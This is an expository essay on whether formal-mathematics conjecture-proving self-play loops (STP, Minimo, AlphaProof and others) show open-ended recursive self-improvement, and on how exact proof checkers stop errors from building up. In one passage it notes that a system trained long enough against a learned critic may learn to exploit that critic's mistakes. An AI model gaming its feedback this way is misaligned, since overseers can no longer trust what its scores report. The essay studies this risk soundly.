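# Formal-mathematics self-play as evidence about open-ended recursive self-improvement

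## What is a conjecture-proving loop, and why is it taken as evidence about self-improving AI?

A conjecture-proving loop is a method of training AI systems in formal mathematics. The system writes its own theorem statements, tries to prove them, trains on the proofs that a checking program accepts, and repeats. Because the system improves by training on its own output, without people supplying new problems or marking answers, some researchers see these loops as an early, small-scale case of a machine that improves itself and gets better at improving itself in the process, an idea discussed since the 1960s. Others think mathematics suits such loops so well that success there is weak evidence about anything else.

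### Formal proofs and proof checkers

Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians judge whether the argument holds. A formal proof is a proof in a programming language with exact rules for what counts as a step. Lean and Isabelle are two such languages. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, illustrate their method for generating theorem statements with a small fact of topology: the interior of an open set is the set itself. (An open set contains none of its boundary points, and the interior of a set is the largest open set inside it.) With one standard proof filled in, and after a line declaring that `s` is a set in a topological space, the theorem reads:

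```
theorem interior_eq_of_open : IsOpen s → interior s = s :=
  fun h => Set.Subset.antisymm interior_subset
    (interior_maximal Set.Subset.rfl h)
```

The first line is the statement that if `s` is open, then its interior equals `s`. The rest is the proof, which uses two facts from Mathlib, Lean's large community library of mathematics. The interior of a set always lies inside the set, and any open set inside `s` also lies inside the interior of `s`. Since `s` is open and lies inside itself, `s` and its interior contain each other, so they are equal.

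A proof checker is a program, such as the kernel of Lean, that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and rules. Here the kernel looks up each fact, confirms that the proof supplies everything the fact needs, and compares the conclusion with the statement. Without the final `h`, which stands for the assumption that `s` is open, the kernel rejects the proof. This rejection is correct because the claim fails for sets that are not open. Such a checker is exact, meaning that when it works as designed, it never accepts a wrong answer to the question as stated.

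But accepting a proof does not show whether the theorem is interesting. If a proof is rejected, we learn only that this attempt failed. Onda and colleagues point out that a statement automatic tools cannot prove may be false, or may just need a better proof.

### One round of the loop

In a conjecture-proving loop, a conjecturer writes new theorem statements and a prover tries to prove them. One model may fill both roles, or two copies of it may fill one each. Training them together is a form of self-play, in which a system generates its own tasks or opponents. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) is a good example of how a round works, because most later work starts from a similar design.

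Before the first round, the model is trained on human-written proof libraries to learn the format of both conjecturing and proving. Each training example for conjecturing contains a lemma and two theorems from the same file whose proofs use it. The model learns to write the later theorem from the lemma and the earlier theorem.

A round then begins with the conjecturer, which receives a theorem that the prover has already proved and a lemma from the proof, and writes a related statement. It is easier to get a language model to write well-formed statements than new ones. When Onda and colleagues had a general-purpose language model write 12,289 statements from 40 Mathlib files, Lean could parse 10,950 of them, but only 4,130 were new. A standard automatic proof tool failed to prove 3,776 of the new statements.

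Next, the prover makes multiple independent attempts at each new statement and at each statement in a given dataset that it has not yet proved. It then trains on the proofs the checker accepts, except those of statements it already proves at least half the time, which Dong and Ma regard as trivial.

The remaining step is to reward the conjecturer, and this is where the design becomes delicate. The basic quantity is the pass rate of a statement *c*:

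pass rate(*c*) = (accepted proofs of *c*) / (attempts at *c*)

Dong and Ma keep a conjecture as a training example for the conjecturer only if its pass rate is above 0 and at most 1/4. If the prover makes 32 attempts, for example, between one and eight must succeed. The proof must also use the lemma that the conjecturer started from, and the statement must not be too long relative to its shortest proof. They then reweight the remaining conjectures to resemble the unproved part of the dataset, because the conjecturer might otherwise produce only one kind of statement.

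*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a graded reward instead. The conjecturer starts from a target problem, a given problem that the prover has so far failed to solve, and tries to write a simpler, related statement. If the prover's pass rate on the statement is *s*, the difficulty score is 1 − *s*, but it is zero when *s* is zero or when the statement is among the easiest 30% of its batch. With eight attempts per statement, one success gives a difficulty score of 7/8. A copy of the original model also scores each statement for relevance and clarity, and the conjecturer's reward is the product of the two scores.

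Both rules avoid two bad incentives. A conjecturer rewarded whenever the prover fails could write false statements, and one rewarded whenever the prover succeeds could write trivial ones. Requiring a low but positive pass rate excludes both without a human judge, because one accepted proof establishes that the statement is provable and the many failures show that it is hard for the current prover. People still choose the thresholds, the filters and the starting dataset.

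### Why a fixed set of statements runs out

A simpler method, expert iteration, has no conjecturer. It samples proofs for a large, fixed collection of statements, trains the prover on the accepted ones, and repeats. This works until the prover has proved the statements within its reach, after which the others yield almost nothing to learn from. Dong and Ma report that when their prover had proved about 11.4% of its dataset, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements succeeded, or roughly one in 19,000. When they trained with a conjecturer, the prover found proofs for at least 47% of the new conjectures. They add that a fixed dataset also limits what there is to learn, since a prover is unlikely to pick up college-level techniques from high-school problems.

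*Designing Game of Theorems* (Nagashima, 2019) had made the structural argument six years earlier. At a 2017 workshop on AI and theorem proving, there was a wave of optimism that self-play could work for proofs as it had for the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the best human players, and its successor AlphaGo Zero had become stronger still by playing only against itself. Nagashima agrees that Go and theorem proving both have exact rules and that a program can determine the result in either, but points out that theorem proving is not a two-player game by default. A Go program that plays itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves, but a theorem doesn't get harder as the prover improves.

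One could turn proving into a game by having two provers compete on the same list of theorems, slightly altering the one that proves more, and playing again. Nagashima asks what happens if the list holds 100 theorems with known proofs plus Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The competition produces a prover that can prove all 100 theorems, and then progress stops. Every variant fails on Goldbach's conjecture, so no small alteration visibly changes the score, and there is no basis for selecting one variant over another.

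Nagashima's remedy is to treat conjecturing and proving as one problem. A prover breaks the target into subgoals and, given enough time, proves some of them. Those subgoals, each weighted by its estimated value for reaching the target, become the test for a rival version of the prover. This was an early design sketch with no experiments. Dong and Ma's 131 successes provide some of the missing evidence and support Nagashima's diagnosis, but they do not show that invented statements can close a gap as large as the one between textbook mathematics and Goldbach's conjecture.

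### Self-improvement, open-endedness and recursion

A loop of this kind easily counts as self-improvement. Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, requires only that an outside observer sees performance keep rising and that the system's own outputs influence what it later learns from. Expert iteration on a fixed dataset meets that standard as long as performance keeps rising, because the prover trains on proofs it wrote. The two properties that would make these loops important are harder to meet.

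Open-endedness is the first. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to some observer. Suppose the observer has seen the first *t* products and tries to predict product number *T*, and write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the size of the error. The definition then has two parts:

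- Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Something harder to predict always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for all *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Having seen more of the past always helps.

A television showing random noise fails on novelty because a viewer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing left to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it fails on learnability because watching the earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one. The same test applies to theorems. A conjecturer that writes ever longer variants of one inequality can continue indefinitely, but a mathematician who has spotted the pattern will find nothing new in them.

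Whether a loop counts as open-ended depends on the observer and on how long they watch. Hughes and colleagues also distinguish systems that stay open-ended over any length of time from those that do so only for a limited time. Their example of the second kind is an agent that learned tasks in simulated three-dimensional worlds, where novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

The second property, recursion, goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpassed people at every such activity would design better machines than people can, and later machines would all come from machines of this kind. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* credits Eliezer Yudkowsky with the modern definition, in which recursive self-improvement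 expands a system's capacity to improve rather than only raising its performance on tasks.

The strictest version of recursive self-improvement, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change beneficial. A process can be recursive without meeting that standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes Good's idea as a feedback process in the development of technology. This process can involve many AI systems, human researchers and computers, as long as the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for the next.

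Schaul uses the word "recursive" more loosely, for any self-improving system whose outputs return to it as inputs of the same kind. Conjecture-proving loops are recursive in this sense by design, because they take in statements and proofs and produce more of them. To tell whether a loop is also recursive in Yudkowsky's sense, we have to measure its rate of progress.

The loops are connected to Good's idea by training data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) counts an AI that creates better training data for the next generation of AI among the possible forms of recursive improvement. This is what a conjecturer is meant to do. If the effect were strong enough, growth could become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate itself rises as the system improves. Genewein and colleagues add that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow such growth long before it runs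 away, producing an S-shaped curve.

### The optimistic reading

Dong and Ma want an algorithm that can "run and self-improve indefinitely without more data". They model it on human mathematicians, who sharpen their skills on exercises and advance their field by proposing conjectures. Onda and colleagues see the result as a path toward open-ended learning and perhaps artificial general intelligence. Bailey and colleagues write of self-play that "in principle, nothing bounds their learning", but they immediately add that existing loops for language models plateau in practice.

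In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that high-quality human data is running out and that any fixed method of generating synthetic data will soon produce data too easy for the model that trains on it. They say AI needs data that improves as the learner improves, and they cite AlphaProof, a prover from Google DeepMind, as a sign that the shift to such data has begun. AlphaProof started from about a hundred thousand human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof system. This example supports the value of practice against a checker. It is weaker support for the value of inventing theorems, because Silver and Sutton credit the practice and do not mention a conjecturer in that passage.

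There is also a mathematical case for optimism. Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, picture all theorems as points in an infinite network. A line joins two theorems only if every prover in the class under study succeeds on them at nearly the same rate. The conjecturer takes random steps along the lines, from theorems the prover knows to their neighbours, and the prover trains on what the conjecturer finds. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems within the prover's reach then grows exponentially with the number of rounds, given some assumptions about how well provers generalise and one about the network. For any finite set of theorems *A*, there must be a constant κ > 0 such that

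κ · (lines leaving *A*) ≥ (sum, over the theorems in *A*, of the lines at each)

and the same κ has to work for every *A*. In plain terms, the exits from any region must keep pace with its size, so that each round opens up new territory in proportion to the old. A tree in which every theorem branches into several others meets the condition. A long chain does not: a stretch of a hundred theorems has two exits, and so does a stretch of a million.

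Much of the result depends on mathematics being more like the tree than the chain, which nobody has shown. The theorem also counts theorems regardless of their depth. Chen and Li say the growing stock could consist of closely related results, such as ever more complicated arithmetic, and they devote the second half of their paper to making it more diverse. The growth is exponential per round, at a constant percentage rate, rather than hyperbolic as in the runaway scenarios.

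### The sceptical reading

Schaul imagines an optimistic version of the loop, in which a sealed system eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the prime numbers. The system contains Lean, a list of open statements, a reward for each newly proved one, and a growing store of lemmas that it writes for itself. Schaul adds in a footnote that a field with verifiable answers avoids most of the difficulty of feedback, so it does not fully represent self-improvement in general.

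That footnote contains the core of the sceptical case. Schaul argues that a closed system needs feedback that stays aligned with what the outside observer wants, broad enough experience, and enough computing power. In mathematics, the proof checker supplies much of the feedback and stays reliable however long a system trains against it. Elsewhere, the feedback usually comes from a learned critic or a model of human preferences, and a system that trains against either for long enough may learn to exploit its mistakes.

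Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about Go. They count AlphaGo as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that were new to human experts and that the experts could learn from. But they also call it narrow. The game's rules make the search manageable, and self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce science that draws on several distant fields. Formal mathematics is far richer than Go, but it too has fixed rules and automatic checking of results.

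Silver and Sutton concede that earlier self-play systems never moved from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. They expect new systems to do so by learning from signals in the environment, such as exam results, energy consumption or a patient's resting heart rate. Each of these measurements can improve while the thing people care about does not, whereas a formal proof that passes the checker does prove the statement. Much of the disagreement is about whether such measurements can serve the same purpose as a proof checker.

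If mathematics is an unusually favourable case, a loop's failure there is stronger evidence about other fields than its success. A loop may succeed in mathematics because of the checker, so similar success is less certain in a field without one. If a loop stalls even with perfect marking and an endless supply of possible problems, there is more reason to expect trouble in other fields, unless the cause is specific to mathematics.

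### Four claims

Results from these loops could support any of four claims, listed here roughly in order of strength.

1. Self-made tasks help beyond a fixed dataset. To test this, researchers can train the same base model (the pretrained model from which a loop starts) with and without a conjecturer, at equal computing cost, and count the theorems each version proves. A positive result is compatible with a ceiling only slightly higher than before.

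2. The gains continue without a plateau. No finite run can establish this. A long run can refute it, or show that the plateau lies further off than people thought.

3. The loop reaches what its base model could not. A base model that fails in ten attempts may succeed in ten thousand. If it does, training has made a proof cheaper to find, which is useful, but the ability was already there. The comparison has to give the base model a very large number of attempts.

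4. Each gain makes the next one easier. This is the claim that would connect the loops to Good. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a usable test under the name "recursive gain": a system helps to build its own successor, and the successor then needs less work for the next improvement of comparable size, or gets a bigger one out of equal resources. For recursive self-improvement, such gains must continue along a whole sequence of systems. The word "comparable" matters, because the easy theorems go first and a loop that is getting better at improving itself may still slow down on the hard ones that remain. Speed can mislead in the other direction too, since progress may accelerate by the calendar merely because more computers are at work.

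## How much have provers gained from tasks they set themselves?

Provers improve when they train on their own conjectures, but the published gains usually have several causes. A new system may also have made more attempts, trained on more human-written statements, or started from a better base model than the older one. Experiments that hold these factors fixed show a moderate gain from self-made tasks. The much larger jumps in provers' scores since early 2025 are harder to attribute to such tasks.

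### STP's long run

Dong and Ma ran STP for 48 rounds in Lean. Their base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, which DeepSeek had already trained to write Lean proofs. Most of the statements came from LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 problems that software had translated from ordinary language into Lean. The conjecturer wrote 3.6 million conjectures, and the prover made 241 million proof attempts.

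Over so many rounds, small flaws in the choice of conjectures can add up. A conjecture may have a low pass rate only because its formula is messy. To remove such conjectures, Dong and Ma use what they call an elegance filter, which discards the 20% whose statements are longest relative to their shortest proofs.

Dong and Ma added the reweighting step because, in early trials, the conjecturer wrote mostly algebraic manipulations, even when its seed theorems included number theory. For each unproved statement in the human dataset, a program finds the conjecture whose internal representation in the model is most similar. Conjectures that match many unproved statements get more weight when the conjecturer trains, up to roughly three times the average, so the human dataset still influences which conjectures STP generates.

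One conjecture from the last round looks like this beside its seed theorem:

- Seed: 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for every real number x from 0 to 1.
- Conjecture: 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for the same x and every whole number n ≥ 1.

Both are true because multiplying out the right-hand side produces every term on the left, plus others that cannot be negative. Another conjecture, generated from the seed theorem that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, is that the remainder of this division is at most 1. This is weaker than the seed theorem, which implies that the remainder is 0, and Dong and Ma concede that no dataset would be likely to include it. They selected these examples by hand, so the typical conjecture is probably no better. These are exercises rather than discoveries, which is enough for the method to work.

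By the end of the run, STP had solved 28.5% of the problems in LeanWorkbook. The best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.2%.

### What the conjectures contributed

That comparison overstates the benefit of self-play. The 13.2% comes from InternLM2.5-StepProver, a different model that searches for a proof one step at a time. A cumulative solve rate also rises with the number of attempts, and STP made 32 attempts per round at each unproved statement, or about 1,500 over the whole run at a statement it never proved.

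For a fairer comparison, Dong and Ma also trained DeepSeek's model further by expert iteration, with the same number of attempts per round as STP. Expert iteration made 64 attempts at each statement, while STP made 32 and used the other half of its attempts on conjectures. STP still proved more of LeanWorkbook, and it also beat an improved version of expert iteration.

The Isabelle experiment began with Llemma-7b, a general mathematical language model, and ran STP for 58 rounds. For comparison, saved copies of the model from two points in the run were also continued with expert iteration, or with proof sampling and no further training. From both points, STP's solve rate rose faster than that of either alternative. Since the starting model, the dataset and the number of attempts were the same, the conjectures must account for most of the difference. Writing them takes little extra compute,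 because the prover makes more than 60 attempts for every conjecture.

Dong and Ma attribute STP's gains to the denser feedback from conjectures, since only about one in 19,000 attempts at the unproved statements succeeded in the Isabelle run. But their audit of LeanWorkbook complicates this explanation. They checked by hand 20 randomly chosen statements that STP had failed to prove in Lean, and found that 13 were unprovable. One of the 13 was that f(f(x) + 1) = f(x) + 1 for every function f, which is false if f is always zero. The original problem presumably described a particular f, and that description was lost.

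From this sample, Dong and Ma estimate that even a perfect prover could solve only between 38.7% and 68.5% of the dataset. STP solved 28.5%, which is between two fifths and three quarters of that maximum. The audit also implies that expert iteration wasted many of its attempts on false statements, so a cleaner dataset would have made it a stronger rival to STP. Successes would still have been rare, because even if two thirds of the unproved statements in Isabelle were also unprovable, the success rate on the others was below one in 6,000.

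Problems outside the training data are a better test of skill. miniF2F contains high-school problems and ProofNet college-level ones. The table gives the percentage that each model solved with 128 and with 3,200 attempts per problem.

| Model | miniF2F, 128 | miniF2F, 3,200 | ProofNet, 128 | ProofNet, 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.4 | 53.3 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Base model after DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 54.9 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
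| STP, final training without conjectures | 58.3 | – | 17.4 | – |
| STP, LeanWorkbook only, 24 rounds | 57.2 | 61.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
| STP, full run | 61.2 | 65.0 | 19.5 | 23.9 |

With 128 attempts, the full version of STP solves 10.8 percentage points more of miniF2F than its base model. We can attribute part of this gain to STP's own conjectures. After the last round, Dong and Ma retrained the base model on the harder proofs collected during the run. When they left out the proofs of conjectures, the score fell by 2.9 points on miniF2F and 2.1 on ProofNet. This probably understates what the conjectures contributed, because practice on them had helped the prover find many of the remaining proofs.

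Human-written problems also contributed. The full run included the practice sets that accompany miniF2F and ProofNet, and a run without them scored 4 points lower on miniF2F. That run was also half as long, so the practice sets may not explain the whole gap.

The clearest benefit was that STP needed far fewer attempts to find proofs. DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning model solved 60.2% of miniF2F with 102,400 attempts per problem, while STP solved 61.2% with 128. The gain was much smaller on the college-level problems in ProofNet, where STP solved 23.9% and DeepSeek's model solved 22.0% with 3,200 attempts. Dong and Ma hoped that invented exercises would let a prover improve beyond the level of its dataset, but a difference of two points is weak evidence that they did.

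### Starting from the axioms

STP depends on human mathematics, from its base model to its seed theorems. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) removes nearly all of this human input. Its system, Minimo, is a language model that starts with random weights and so has no prior knowledge of mathematics or any language. It receives only the axioms of one field (propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory).

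A randomly initialized model would normally write gibberish, so a program limits it at each step to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. The same model then guides a search through possible proof steps. After each batch, the 10% of proved statements whose proofs had the lowest probability under the model count as hard, and the model learns to write more statements like them. Each run had five batches of 200 conjectures.

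In the first batches, the prover succeeded on only 10% to 20% of the conjectures. Poesia and colleagues made some use of the failures through hindsight relabelling. A failed search often proves something else on the way, and the program treats that result as if it had been the goal. For example, the model may conjecture that 2 + 1 = 0, fail to prove it, and derive 2 + 1 = 3 in the process. The new theorem becomes a training example for both conjecturing and proving. Without relabelling, the conjecturer in all three fields ended up proposing only easy statements.

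Minimo improved with relabelling. In group theory, the average proof of a conjecture grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. Poesia and colleagues also tested the system on theorems that people had chosen, with 35 from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which teaches beginners to use Lean. It solved more theorems from both sources as training went on. Only the final version could prove that succ(*n*) + *m* = succ(*n* + *m*), where succ means "the next number", a proof that requires induction on the right variable.

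These gains can only have come from Minimo's practice on statements of its own, because it never trained on a human-written theorem, its base model was untrained, and every version had the same search budget in the tests. But Poesia and colleagues compared Minimo only with its own earlier versions, so we don't know whether human-written exercises would have improved it faster.

The improvement also slowed in the last rounds, and the conjectures became harder mainly by becoming longer. Early conjectures in group theory included *e* = *e*, where *e* is the identity element, which leaves any element unchanged when multiplied by it. In the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if *e* = (*g*⁻¹)², then *e*² = *e*(*e*(*e*((*g*⁻¹)²))), which reduces to *e* = *e*. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a growing library of theorems. Minimo proves everything from the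 axioms, and proofs without lemmas can be exponentially longer than proofs with them.

### Building a library

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, gave a similar system the library that Minimo lacked. They worked in propositional logic with three axioms and one rule of inference. Each search could take at most seven steps, and any theorem reached on the way became a goal for later searches. The system periodically chose some of its theorems and made each available as a single step, so later searches could reach results whose full proofs were longer than seven steps.

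To choose theorems for the library, the system first dropped those that were special cases of others. It then prioritized theorems it had proved before but could not reliably prove again, because reusing those as lemmas saves the most work. After six generations, the library held 38 theorems.

By then the system had discovered tens of thousands of theorems, which covered 9 of 30 problems from Kleene's textbook. OpenAI's GPT-5, on its highest reasoning setting, solved 7. Ota and colleagues do not claim that their system is the better prover, and the comparison is uneven because their system had run more than a million short searches, while GPT-5 had one attempt per problem.

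Their other experiment isolates the effect of the library by putting its 38 theorems into the prompt. This raised the success rates of GPT-4o and several versions of GPT-5. Each model was compared with itself without the library, so the gain came from the library. Some of the help was modest, though. One problem that GPT-5 solved only with the library was *A* → (¬*A* → *B*), which says that a claim and its negation together imply anything. The library already contained ¬*A* → (*A* → *B*), the same fact with the two assumptions swapped.

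A library can also help a model that nobody can retrain. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (Kasaura, Onda et al., 2025) tested this with OpenAI's o3. In the paper's Conjecturing-Proving Loop, o3 reads the theorems and proofs found so far and writes new conjectures. It then tries to prove each one up to 16 times, using Lean's error messages as a guide, and every proved conjecture joins the library.

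The experiment used three little-known types of set from topology. Kasaura and colleagues gave them neutral labels so that o3 could not rely on anything it had read about them. They tested whether the loop would rediscover a theorem published in 1965, that the intersection of two "alpha-open" sets is alpha-open. It did so in 5 of 20 runs. For comparison, they had o3 write each statement together with its proof, using the same number of tokens. This simpler loop produced about three times as many theorems, 328 per run against 106, but never rediscovered the 1965 theorem.

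Kasaura and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Let *s* be the probability that o3 writes a given statement and *r* the probability that one attempt to prove it succeeds. If we ignore the effect of the library, the two loops find the theorem at rates proportional to

- *s* · *r* in the simpler loop, where each statement gets a single attempt;
- *s* · (1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ) when the prover makes up to *N* attempts at each statement.

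If o3 is equally likely to write two statements, one with *r* = 0.8 and one with *r* = 0.02, the simpler loop finds the easy theorem 40 times as often as the hard one. With 16 attempts per statement, the ratio falls below four. Part of the loop's success therefore comes from using more of its compute on hard statements rather than from learning from earlier results.

To measure the learning, Kasaura and colleagues had o3 prove the target again. It succeeded in 7 of 80 attempts with the libraries that preceded the target's discovery, and in none of 80 with only the definitions. o3 could reprove 99% of the loop's 2,123 theorems with the library and 91% without it. Their published proof of the target uses none of the library's theorems as lemmas, so o3 seems to have learned techniques from the examples rather than used their results.

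The five libraries tested on the target all came from successful runs, so an average library would probably help less. The base model matters too. Kasaura and colleagues did not use the newer GPT-5 because it performed too well on these problems at the start.

### Variants of a single hard problem

AlphaProof, the best-known formal prover, learned mostly from human problems. It combines a pretrained language model with AlphaZero, the training method used earlier to master Go, chess and shogi. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), a separate model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean statements, and AlphaProof spent weeks trying to prove or disprove them. Nature Asia (2025), summarising the full paper in *Nature* that November, puts the number of translated statements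 at 80 million. The figures are compatible if each problem had many translations. A bad translation does less harm here than in STP, because AlphaProof can learn from disproving a false statement.

During the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and trained on its proofs of them until it found a full solution. For example, it might first try to prove a claim only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some limit. Rute (2024) reported these examples on the Lean community's forum, drawing on an interview with Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. These variants resemble the conjectures in Bailey and colleagues' later loop, which also start from a problem the prover has failed to solve.

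AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, at the top of the silver-medal range. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand. The systems took up to three days on some problems, whereas the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

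AlphaProof's result was a major advance in formal proving, but we can't tell from it how much the variants helped. Google DeepMind's announcement compares AlphaProof with human contestants. To isolate the effect of the variants, we would need its score after an equally long search without them. Some of the success may reflect three days of computing, and much of the rest depended on a million human-made problems.

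### Where formal provers stand in 2026

In early 2025, STP had the best scores among provers that write a whole proof at once, but by the middle of that year other systems scored far higher. On PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate competition problems, STP solved 8 of 644. Onda and colleagues report that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 49 of 658, and 88.9% of miniF2F, compared with 65.0% for STP. In DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 671 billion parameters splits a problem into subgoals and a much smaller model proves them. A model writes the subgoals, but they are parts of a given problem rather than new exercises.

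Some contests are now too easy to distinguish the leading systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (April 2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition, and that AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12. Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems. AxiomProver has proved an open research conjecture about numerical semigroups, which are sets of whole numbers closed under addition.

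General-purpose models supply some of the ideas in these results. In January 2026, Aristotle produced a Lean proof for problem 728 in the collection of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, working from an informal argument that GPT-5.2 Pro had written. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes it as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem autonomously, with no earlier solution in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) classes the Erdős problems solved by then as low-hanging fruit, and notes that another of them, number 397, had already appeared in a Chinese selection test in 2012. It also reports that an experimental general-purpose model from OpenAI had reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Stronger base models can evidently improve results considerably without a conjecture-proving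 loop in Lean.

It is unclear whether the strongest provers train on tasks they set themselves. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* attributes Seed-Prover 1.5's ability to training in tool use and describes Aristotle as a fine-tuned model combined with tree search and informal reasoning. Neither description includes a conjecturer, although the developers may use one without saying so. Kasaura and colleagues list the original Seed-Prover among systems that invent and prove lemmas on the way to a harder theorem, but inventing a lemma during a proof does not by itself train the model. AlphaProof is the clearest documented case of a leading prover that trained on its own problems, which its developers describe as variations on the ones it was trying to solve.

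## What does an exact proof checker protect against?

The provers described so far trained largely on proofs they had written themselves. An imperfect checker would let some wrong proofs into the training data, and each one would make the next version of the model more likely to write similar ones. An exact checker keeps wrong proofs out however long the loop runs. We can judge how much this protection matters by working out how fast errors would build up without it, and then looking at experiments in which researchers weakened or removed the checker.

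### How a small error rate becomes a large one

Suppose a model makes many attempts at a problem. Let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, which equals the pass rate if the checker is exact and accepts every correct answer. Let *f* be the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that an imperfect checker accepts, and assume that this checker also accepts every correct answer. The accepted answers then consist of the correct ones, a share *p* of all attempts, and the wrong ones that slip through, a share *f*(1 − *p*). So

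wrong share of accepted answers = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*))

A checker with *f* = 0.1% catches 999 of every 1,000 wrong answers. The table shows what it still lets into the training data.

| Correct attempts | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| 131 in 2.5 million | 95% |

The last row uses STP's success rate on the statements it had not yet proved. With this checker, the prover would have trained on about 2,500 wrong proofs alongside the 131 correct ones. To keep wrong proofs below 1% of the total, the checker could accept at most about one in every 1.9 million wrong proofs.

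Errors therefore hardly matter on easy problems and matter most on the hardest ones, where a loop can gain the most.

The 0.1% checker would also harm the conjecturer's training. A false statement has no correct proof, so any proof of it that the checker accepts is an error. If the prover makes 32 attempts at a false statement, the 0.1% checker has about a 3% chance of accepting at least one of them. One success in 32 is within the range that STP rewards, so the conjecturer would learn to write more statements like this one. With an exact checker, the statement's pass rate is zero and STP discards it.

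### Model collapse and what checking can repair

Model collapse is the decline that can follow when each version of a model trains mainly on the previous version's output. Part of the decline comes from errors, which each version inherits and adds to. The rest comes from a loss of variety. If a model uses a technique in one proof in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 proofs has a 37% chance of containing no example of it, in which case the next version cannot learn it from the sample. Adding human-written data in every round limits the damage, but a loop meant to run without new human data needs another remedy.

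Checking is such a remedy, at least for errors, because it adds information that the model's own output lacks. Suppose each new version reproduces exactly the mix of correct and wrong answers in its training data. Without a checker, the mix never improves, but the 0.1% checker multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by 1,000 each round. A prover that succeeds once in 19,000 attempts would get training data that is 5% correct. The next version would succeed in 5% of its attempts, and 98% of its accepted answers would be correct. Training data that is 95% wrong can therefore still improve the prover, because the prover's own attempts were correct far less often.

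Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rejected answers as well as accepted ones. It makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Write *b* for the share of wrong answers. In their simplest model, it changes at the rate

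d*b*/d*t* = −η · (*J*/σ) · *b*²(1 − *b*)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ measures how much the scores vary. *J* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Everything except *J* is positive while the model gives both correct and wrong answers, so the sign of *J* decides the outcome. If the checker accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, they replace the correct ones. Rad and colleagues saw the outcome switch at *J* = 0 when they trained a small model to write Python and artificially added noise to the marking.

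The equation also implies that no checker can help if every answer is wrong. In that case *b* = 1, and training changes nothing because there is no correct answer to make more likely.

Checking also does not restore variety. In the full model, which has several correct ways to solve a problem, the way that was most common at the start eventually displaces the others, even with a perfect checker. A proof checker accepts a correct proof even if a thousand earlier proofs used the same method. Exact checking thus protects a loop against the accumulation of errors, but preventing the loss of variety, the other half of model collapse, depends on the conjecturer and on whoever designs the loop.

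### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

Experiments on fixed sets of tasks partly support this tolerance for noise. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems, using unit tests (sample inputs with known correct outputs) to mark the answers. With a set probability, they swapped passes and failures for a whole group of attempts. With up to 20% noise, their main model scored within one percentage point of its score after training without noise. It lost about two points at 30% noise and much more at 40%.

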